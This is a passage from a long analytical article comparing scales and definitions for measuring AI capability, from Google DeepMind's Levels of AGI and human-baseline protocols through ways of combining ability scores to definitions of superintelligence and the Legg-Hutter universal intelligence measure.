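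The phrase "skilled adults" can cover very different groups. In the example of English writing, it includes anyone literate and fluent. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* treats skilled adults as human experts. Suppose a million adults in a country write fluent English, and the best 10,000 are its professional writers. A system at the 90th percentile of either group would be "Expert", but it would have 100,000 people ahead of it, including every professional, if the group were all million adults, and only 1,000 if the group were the professionals.

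Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with the population their definition specifies. The Expert level requires a system to match 90 percent of adults who have the relevant skill, but they put DALL-E 2 at that level because it makes better images than most people can draw. DALL-E 2 might also match 90 percent of skilled adults, but outperforming most people doesn't show that it does.

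Level 1 (Emerging) compares systems with unskilled humans instead of skilled adults. Someone who knows no Finnish would score close to zero at translating it, so a system that gets a few sentences right is at Level 1. So is a system that does better than 49 percent of Finnish translators. For a skill that almost everyone has, such as recognizing a familiar face, it is hard to say who counts as unskilled. Because Level 1 covers such a wide range of ability on specialized tasks, the step from Emerging to Competent can be far larger for one task than for another.

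Level 0 is for systems that are not AI, however well they perform. A calculator is at Level 0 even though it multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than any person, while an AI program that does worse than an unskilled human has no level at all. Excluding calculators is reasonable in a scheme for AI, but "Level 0" makes them look like the worst performers. Placing them there because they are not AI also fits poorly with the principle of judging only capabilities.

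The width of Level 4 depends on how many people have the skill. A system at the 99th percentile has 100 people ahead of it if 10,000 people have the skill, and a million ahead of it if 100 million do. Deep Blue is at Level 4 even though it won a match against the world champion, which makes more sense given how much stronger later chess engines became.

Level 5 has no upper limit, so a general system slightly better than the best person at every task and one that outdoes the entire scientific community would both be ASI. Morris and colleagues add that a superhuman system might have skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. They reason that it would outperform everyone at these by definition. But since no adult has these skills, there is nobody to rank the system against.

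### Grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the table has only a narrow column and a general one, although generality comes in degrees. They consider this division too coarse for forecasting an AI's effects on society. They propose five grades of generality above zero instead, and apply them to four systems.

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
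| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive tasks | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

The finer grades separate systems that the original table groups together. The table lists both AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems, but AlphaZero plays three board games and Stockfish only one. AlphaZero seems to be G.2 and Stockfish G.1 by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's descriptions. A car that can drive itself in a city is also more general than a Go program, though both are narrow.

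The objection applies more to the table than to the underlying definition. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be any size, but they don't report the intermediate sizes.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades also have a gap, because they include no standard for how well a system must do a task for it to count. ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3 for "mastery" of several domains, though Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as only Emerging at most tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gets G.3, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit it with stronger reasoning. The two models differ in their grades for autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of the goals they can pursue, none of which measures skill directly.

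Combining the two schemes would fill both gaps. An evaluator could report how general a system is at each level of performance, for example G.4 at Emerging, G.3 at Competent and G.1 at Superhuman. This takes three entries instead of one, but nobody has to decide how many tasks count as "most".

### Whether the levels can settle a claim

Even a well-designed scale is of limited use in a dispute if two evaluators can place the same system at different levels. Aguilera Briones scored definitions of AGI on how well they could settle public claims that AGI has arrived, and gave the Levels of AGI the following marks.

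| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can people turn it into a test? | Partial | It sets requirements for a benchmark but supplies none |
| Does it require breadth? | High | Generality is one of its dimensions |
| Is it explicit about autonomy? | High | Autonomy has a separate scale |
| Does it specify the comparison with people? | Partial | It uses percentiles, but the link from percentiles to levels needs more detail |
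| Does it keep the same meaning over time? | Partial | Revisions are public, but no fixed procedure governs them |

No other definition scored high on autonomy, but two scored high on three criteria. One of them, from *A Definition of AGI*, uses a well-educated adult as its only point of comparison and tests ten areas of cognitive ability. It scored high for its comparison with people. Its scale stops at AGI, which it sets at 100 percent, so it has no counterpart to the higher levels.

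The high score for breadth looks generous. Under Aguilera Briones's rules, a definition earns a high score if it fixes the range of domains in advance or requires the system to succeed under conditions nobody prepared it for. It should get only a partial score if it lets people choose the tasks when they apply it. Morris and colleagues require breadth but leave the set of tasks open, which fits the partial score better. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree with the scores.

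Aguilera Briones also examined who controls each definition, but did not score the answer. Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, wrote the Levels of AGI, and no outside body certifies a system's level or hears appeals. The example systems include Google's own Gemini, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Aguilera Briones does not treat this as evidence that the placements are biased. But Google has an interest in how its systems rank, so a level would be more credible if an independent evaluator had chosen the tasks and run the tests.

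## Human samples, uneven abilities and the overall level

An evaluator needs test results from a group of people to place a system at that group's 90th percentile, and the Levels of AGI included none. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to collect such results. Legg and Morris worked on both schemes.

Under the protocol, an evaluator first tests the system on a broad set of tasks covering ten cognitive faculties. A large sample of people then does the same tasks, and the evaluator calculates what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentages, with no overall level.

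Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it too.

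### Giving people and systems the same test

The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them, because a model trained on the questions may be repeating the answers. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Each faculty also needs tests in several formats, because a test's format can raise or lower the scores of both people and AI systems.

People and systems get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts work. But if the system can look up answers, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Letting the human sample search too makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures searching, not memory.

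Existing baselines often fall short of this standard. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that many were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons. The new protocol hasn't yet solved this problem. Its three example profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report a shortage of good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

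### Which people to test

Burnell and colleagues propose testing adults who have completed upper secondary school or something equivalent, in a sample that matches the demographic makeup of the population. They want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability, but also to consist of people whose abilities have had time to develop. Levels of AGI instead ranks a system among adults who have the skill in question.

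The same system can get opposite grades when it is compared with these two populations. In the earlier example, only one adult in 1,000 can translate from Finnish into Portuguese. A system that gets a few sentences right would outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample but rank near the bottom among the translators. The problem is smaller for faculties everybody uses, such as attention or memory, and the protocol is mainly meant for these. Burnell and colleagues say that developers still need to test a system on the work they plan to give it.

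The schooling requirement also raises the baseline. Suppose 20 percent of adults never finished upper secondary school and, in the extreme case, they are also the lowest-scoring 20 percent. The median of the remaining 80 percent is then the 60th percentile of all adults. The proposal doesn't specify which country's adults the sample should represent, although the share who finish upper secondary school varies widely between countries.

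### The top of the human range

An evaluator can learn little about the best people from a random sample of ordinary size. A sample of 100 people has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from the top 1 percent. The evaluator needs 299 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

Even a sample that includes someone from the top 1 percent will probably miss the very best performers. For a normally distributed skill, the expected best score keeps rising as the sample grows.

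| People tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | On a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 173 |

A system that scores 145 on this scale would probably beat everyone in a sample of 100. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people would still score higher, so beating everyone in the sample would not make the system superhuman.

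Percentiles near the top are uncertain too. If a system outperforms 99 of 100 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true percentile runs from about 94.6 to 99.97. This means that between one person in 18 and one in about 4,000 is better than the system, so the result is compatible with both the Expert and the Exceptional level. If it outperforms 990 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 98.2 and 99.5, which still includes the boundary between the two levels at 99.

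Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best human score in the sample on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also tends to rise as evaluators recruit more people, so the same system could pass with a small sample and fail with a large one. They instead describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, and say that even this result would need further scrutiny because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

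An evaluator can avoid the problem by recruiting the best people instead of sampling at random. This works for chess, where the best players are known from tournaments. There are no comparable tournaments for attention or metacognition, so for most of the ten faculties it is unclear whom to recruit.

### One person or a panel

A single test can have two different human baselines. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of ARC Prize's reasoning test, consists of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The average participant solved about 60 percent of the tasks, but each task was solved by at least two of the participants. A system that scored 80 percent would do better than the average participant but worse than the participants taken together.

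A panel can score 100 percent on the second baseline even if no member solves every task. Suppose that ten people attempt each task and that each has a 60 percent chance of solving it, independently of the others. At least two of them will succeed on 99.8 percent of the tasks. With five people per task, the figure is 91 percent. A panel's score therefore depends on its size as well as its members' ability. The score shows that the puzzles are within human reach, but a system that falls short of 100 percent may still outperform every individual who took part.

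### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. The third kind of system is at the 99th percentile on all ten. The protocol has no overall level, but these descriptions work like a minimum rule, because one faculty below the median puts a system in the first group however strong the other nine are. The Levels of AGI, by contrast, require a system to meet the standard on only "most" tasks.

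Most people would be in the first group as well. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The share is higher than that because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 is above the median on all ten, so about 90 percent of people would not meet the standard. It is a reasonable standard for a system that should have no serious weakness, but a demanding definition of "human-level".

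### Two systems under four rules

Suppose system A is at the 95th percentile on nine abilities and the 5th percentile on the tenth, while system B is at the 80th percentile on all ten. The geometric mean in the table is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

| Rule | System A | System B | Higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86 | 80 | A |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 80 | B |
| Minimum | 5 | 80 | B |
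| "Most tasks", with the Levels of AGI boundaries | Expert | Competent | A |

The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Under the mean, a point counts the same whichever ability it comes from. Strengths compensate only partly under the geometric mean and not at all under the minimum. Under the "most tasks" rule, the weak ability has no effect, so system A would still be Expert if it scored zero there.

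How much a developer can raise system A's grade by improving one ability also depends on the rule. Raising the weak ability from the 5th to the 15th percentile adds 1 point to the mean, 8 to the geometric mean and 10 to the minimum. Raising a strong ability from the 95th to the 99th adds 0.4 to the mean, 0.3 to the geometric mean and nothing to the minimum. Neither change affects the "most tasks" grade.

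When the scores are percentiles, the geometric mean also gives a different result depending on whether we count the people behind the system or the people ahead of it. System A is at the 95th percentile on nine abilities, so 5 percent of people are ahead of it on those, and 95 percent are ahead on the tenth. The geometric mean of its percentiles is 71, but the geometric mean of the percentages ahead is 6.7, which corresponds to about the 93rd percentile. The results differ because the geometric mean gives extra weight to small numbers, and the strong abilities have the small numbers when we count the people ahead. The ordinary mean gives 86 percent behind and 14 percent ahead, which agree.

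### An AGI score from 0 to 100

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the mean in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
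| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and a third of that gain came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. These results cover models up to 2025, and OpenAI has released more capable ones since.

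A system earns points for tasks on a fixed list, such as deciding whether two made-up words rhyme or drawing circles with a computer mouse, and human graders can judge for themselves whether it has succeeded. GPT-5's score of 57 percent therefore doesn't mean that it outperforms 57 percent of adults. Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which probably excludes most college-educated adults.

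Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. Leaving out speed, which is not among Google DeepMind's ten faculties, would raise GPT-5's score to 60 percent. Counting memory storage twice would lower it to 52 percent.

The more serious difficulty is that a high total can hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage. Such a system would have a kind of amnesia and be much less useful than its total suggests, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that comparison is right, the scores shouldn't be averaged, because an average lets nine high scores make up for a very low one.

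Strengths can also hide weaknesses during testing. Developers can give a model a very long text to work from, so that it seems to remember things it has never stored, but this becomes slow and expensive on work that builds up over days or weeks. They can also connect it to a search engine, which makes its unreliable recall of facts less noticeable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is. Google DeepMind's protocol would give a system credit for any workaround built into it, unless a particular test ruled it out.

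### Penalizing the weak abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored both models with rules that allow less compensation. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives system A a score of 34, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so that the final score doesn't depend on a single rule.

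| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Average from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 | 7 | 24 |

(The mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than in the table from *A Definition of AGI*.)

Under these rules, the quickest way to raise GPT-5's score would be to give it some long-term memory. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise identical. The mean rises by only 3 points, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55.

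Part of that jump comes from how zero scores are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 rather than 16, and its average over the range of *p* would be about 36 rather than 24. A test with a few dozen questions can't distinguish between these two levels of ability, but the final score depends on which one the evaluator assumes.

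The same issue arises within each ability, where scores for narrower skills have to be combined first. GPT-5 got 6 points out of 10 for hearing because it transcribes speech well and has a fairly good voice, but it got none for rhythm or musical judgment. Fourati shows that taking a geometric mean of the narrower scores lowers the hearing score from 60 percent to nearly zero. Someone who follows every conversation but can't tell which of two notes is higher would also score nearly zero. A rule this strict makes most sense when the task requires every skill being combined.

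Fourati supports the stricter measure by comparing its results with scores on hard tests. GPT-5's 24 percent on that measure is closer than its ordinary mean to its ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were 10 and 18 percent in two configurations. GPT-4's 7 percent is similarly close to its 6 percent on another hard test. This is weak evidence because test scores depend on how hard the questions are, so an easier reasoning test would have matched the ordinary mean instead.

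### Scales without a total

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoided choosing a rule by not combining its ratings into an overall level. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have nine separate scales, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the highest stands for full human equivalence. The OECD placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on each scale.

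Separate scales suit an organization that advises education and labor ministries, because a ministry planning for schools needs to know more about AI's language and reasoning than about how well robots handle objects. The scales have two drawbacks. Readers may average the nine numbers themselves, even though level 3 in language may not be as close to human ability as level 3 in vision. Also, a scale that ends at human equivalence can't record anything beyond it.

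### The objection that no single level exists

Some writers think the problem with combining abilities is more basic than the choice of rule. Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has found a measurement that ranks them. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which people can't do, but that doesn't place it above people in intelligence.

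Kelly also argued that minds face engineering trade-offs, so no single AI will do everything people do better than they do it. He noted that machines as a class can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at all physical tasks. However, the trade-offs imply only that a general system won't beat a specialized one built with the same resources. A general system with far more resources than a human brain could lose to the specialized systems and still beat people at everything.

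In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. A formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. For example, two reasonable rules rank System A first and two rank System B first.

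Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, can recognize objects under a huge range of conditions and then mislabel a picture after a change that people can't see. They deny that such a mistake proves a lack of general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't prove that a person can't see. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that tend to accompany high scores in people. They expect AI to become very capable without ever going through a phase in which its mix of abilities looks human.

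Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using human ability as the standard. They argue that people are specialized for the tasks that mattered to their survival and seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

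Goldfeder and colleagues seem to be right that people aren't general, but a percentile only requires people to have taken the test. Their proposed alternative, an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, still compares AI with people. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks, which is a clearer unit than most. Somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important and how to combine the learning speeds.

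### Whether one number can rank language models

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested the idea of a single dimension with data. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this with a general factor, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60 percent. Krakauer did the same calculation for language models released between 2019 and 2025, using public benchmarks as the tests.

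One factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor usually accounts for less of the variation among people. Much of the agreement between benchmarks arose because newer models were better at everything, but the factor still accounted for 77 percent of the variation after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

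The factor seemed to weaken over time. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent over the next six months, and 64 percent after September 2024, when models trained for long chains of reasoning appeared. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialization. But the last period has only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. When all the models are analyzed together, the factor still accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation on these four benchmarks.

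Language models can show a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so an ability that every model lacks doesn't affect it. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model scored zero on a memory test, adding that test would not change the general factor, even though people would do far better on it. One number may be enough to rank language models on these benchmarks but not to compare them with people. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because none of the five covers hearing, vision or physical skill.

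### Comparing profiles under a stated rule

The objections do not rule out all comparisons. If one system scores at least as high as another on every ability, any rule that never lowers a grade for a higher score will rank it at least as high. GPT-5 equals or exceeds GPT-4 on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so it ranks at least as high whatever the weights. The weights do affect the size of the improvement, and they affect the ranking of systems A and B because each is better at something.

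When each of two profiles is higher on some capabilities, like this, the purpose of the comparison can determine how much each capability counts. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a method for employers in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They labeled about 19,500 benchmark questions by how much each one demands of various mental capabilities, then estimated a profile for each of six AI systems from its right and wrong answers. Separately, they asked 410 employees in six kinds of work to choose the five capabilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and divide 100 points among those five.

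Chilson and Schwitzgebel combine the two with a weighted generalized mean. In their main results they set *p* to 0, which gives a weighted geometric mean, and they also examine other values of *p*. Under the same formula, system A would score 95 for a job that doesn't use its weak ability, 71 for one that gives that ability 10 percent of the weight, and 39 for one that gives it 30 percent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all three scores, since each rates A for a particular job and none is its true level of intelligence. Anybody who disagrees can change the weights and recalculate.

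A high score doesn't show that a system is good enough to do the job, because employees judged how important each capability is, not how much of it the work requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing which systems to try out. The scores also don't yet show how a system compares with people. The demand levels run from 0 to 5, and the team had in mind that most adults could meet level 1 and only a small minority level 5, but they don't claim that the levels match fixed shares of the population. To turn a profile into percentiles, researchers would have to give a suitable selection of the same questions to a human sample.

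## Levels above the best individual: speed, numbers and quality

If the best person alive solves 50 problems of some kind in a day, a system that solves 51 and one that solves 50,000 get the same percentile. A scale needs another unit to separate them. Writers have proposed comparing a system's speed with a person's, counting how many people it can stand in for, or measuring how far it is above the smartest person. Another proposed measure doesn't refer to people.

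### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

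Speed and numbers have obvious units. A mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a person's does a year of thinking in 53 minutes, and we can count the members of a collective. Quality has no obvious unit, and Bostrom explained it by comparing people with other animals. Chimpanzees lack complex language, so a larger troop could not draw up a contract, no matter how much time it had. An AI might similarly have some ability that people lack.

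Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. Until then, they would be good at different things. A collective does well on work that divides into parts, such as running a chain of restaurants, but he doubted that an office full of mediocre writers could produce a novel to match Proust's.

One system can also combine several of these advantages. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building superintelligence, describes systems that run hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more in working memory and form larger, more effective groups. Aguirre therefore expects them to displace companies and nations as well as individuals.

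### Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) measures superintelligence by quality alone. He defines "AI" as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

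The mouse comparison defines a boundary for AI++ only on a scale with meaningful distances. Otherwise, it just suggests an enormous gap. Suppose a measure gives a mouse 1 and the most intelligent human 1,000. AI++ starts at 1,999 if "as far above" means an equal difference, or at a million if it means an equal ratio. To keep his argument simple, Chalmers assumes that some measure can assign a value to any system, but he acknowledges that people may dispute this.

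Chalmers also assumes that extra speed by itself does not count as extra intelligence. An average human mind running a thousand times as fast would still be AI, not AI+. But Hall expected human-level AI to become epihuman through such a speed-up, so the same machine would rise a level on his scale but not on Chalmers's.

In an example from Chalmers, each generation of machines spends two years of its own time designing a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first design takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many generations would fit into four years if the laws of physics allowed it, which Chalmers doesn't expect. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent. A scale with a single unit would leave out one of these figures.

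### Google DeepMind's 2026 definition of ASI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares ASI with large organizations. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must do this on virtually all tasks of interest to people, and in a tenth of the time or less.

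This is a much higher bar than Level 5 in Levels of AGI, although Shane Legg is an author of both papers. Levels of AGI would count a general system slightly better than the best individual at every task as ASI, but Genewein and colleagues would not. Their AGI matches the Competent level, with roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI, but they don't give it a separate level.

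Genewein and colleagues fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the experts could use whatever technology existed at the time of the comparison, the standard would keep rising. The experts could even build an ASI and let it do the task, so no system could ever outperform them by much. Genewein and colleagues think ten years from 2010 is too short to build one. History supports this, since an entire industry that started from 2010 technology had reached only GPT-3 by 2020, which was far from ASI.

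The fixed date also makes the comparison impossible to carry out, because an evaluator would have to recruit tens of thousands of experts who knew of nothing discovered after 2010 and employ them for a decade on each problem. Evaluators would instead have to estimate the human result from what large companies and research fields have achieved, but these were rarely as well coordinated as the definition requires. Genewein and colleagues mean the best result the experts could hypothetically achieve, whether through a team of the ideal size or through their single best member.

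They also consider a "human obsolescence" test, which compares the system alone with the system working alongside a large group of people. If the two perform almost identically, the system is an ASI. The test doesn't need to specify a date, because the people can use any tools they like. Someone could also try it on a small scale, as chess players have done by pairing a person with an engine. The tasks must be difficult, though, because a simple program that never loses at tic-tac-toe also gains nothing from human help.

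Genewein and colleagues expect this bar to be higher than their main one, perhaps much higher, because people might still add something to systems already far beyond any human organization. They prefer the main definition partly because the other one's name could mislead readers. Even if people could add no useful thinking, the system would still need them to determine which results were worth having.

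### The Legg-Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues don't set an exact threshold for ASI. They justify this with a theoretical measure that treats intelligence as a continuous quantity and isn't based on human performance. Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it chooses its actions |
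| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| *E* | The set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total reward limited to 1 |
| *K*(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, called its Kolmogorov complexity |
| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's intelligence (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon) |

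The measure is a weighted average of how well an agent does in every possible environment. An environment's weight halves with each additional bit in the shortest program for it, so simple environments count most. If the shortest program for one environment has 3 bits and the shortest for another has 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second gets 0.1125 from the pair, while an agent that scores 0.8 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second gets only 0.101.

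The score can take any value within its range, so AGI and ASI could be far apart on it. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world and giving simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Other agents can do better in particular environments, but none has a higher average reward when environments are weighted by their initial probabilities.

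No program can compute the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program that simulates one. Checking whether a shorter program would work means running it, and some programs run forever though no one can prove that they will. AIXI is also uncomputable, so a real system can only approximate it. Approximations improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that simple versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

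The choice of programming language also affects the score, and changing it could reverse the ranking of two agents. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to its length. Theorists often regard this constant as irrelevant, but a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million (2²⁰).

Even with a settled language, the measure would not show where people are on the continuum, and it would give weight to countless environments that nobody cares about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as an example of wrongly presenting a goal as neutral, because any idea of intelligence involves a judgment about which abilities are desirable. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the measure to tasks of present or future human interest. That would make it more relevant, but a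 strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and somebody would have to choose the tasks. Genewein and colleagues don't use the measure literally. It supports the idea that intelligence could extend far beyond the human range, but no one can use it to grade a system.

### A statistical margin over groups of experts

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) tries to make superintelligence testable. It borrows the idea of ranked levels from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the energy they use. The levels run from AAI-0, for software that follows a fixed script, to AAI-4, for full AGI, and AAI-5, for superintelligence.

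To reach AAI-5, a system has to beat groups of human experts on every family of tasks. The evaluator calculates a margin for each family:

*m* = (*q*ₐ − *q*ₕ) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *q*ₐ and *q*ₕ are the average scores of the AI and the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of tasks is *n*, and *s* is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference between the two scores. Chojecki suggests a minimum margin of 2.

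Suppose the AI averages 0.82 and the experts average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10. On 25 tasks, the margin is 0.02 / (0.10 / 5), or 1, and the AI fails. On 100 similar tasks, the margin is 0.02 / (0.10 / 10), or 2, and the AI passes. The evaluator has more evidence in the second case that the AI is ahead, but the AI is no better. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.002 would be enough to pass.

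The margin therefore indicates how confident an evaluator can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Dividing the lead by *s* alone would come closer to measuring that distance, since it would give 0.2 for any number of tasks. But it wouldn't help where the experts already score near the top of the scale. If they average 0.98, no system can lead by more than 0.02. Chojecki also leaves the size of the expert group open and lets the best existing automated system take its place, in which case the margin doesn't compare the AI with people.

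AAI-5 also requires low cost, regular autonomous improvements and a large gain over AAI-4 on a combined index, among other things. Together these requirements make the level much harder to reach than the margin alone would, but they measure different things. For example, a system that outperformed every expert group but had stopped improving would not reach AAI-5.

Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that whenever the system's margin over the experts is too small, the margin must grow by at least a minimum amount for each unit of resources. A margin that keeps growing at this rate will reach 2, so the proof gives no independent reason to expect superintelligence.

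### Comparing the levels by headcount

Hall's upper levels and Google DeepMind's ASI can both be measured by the number of people whose combined working rate the system matches. If 20,000 experts need ten years for a project and the system needs one year, it works at the rate of 200,000 experts.

| Level | Human comparison | Equivalent working rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman (Levels of AGI) | The best individual at each task | Not specified |
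| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent individual | Not specified, since speed doesn't count |
| Epihuman (Hall) | 1,000 very bright people on one project | 1,000 people |
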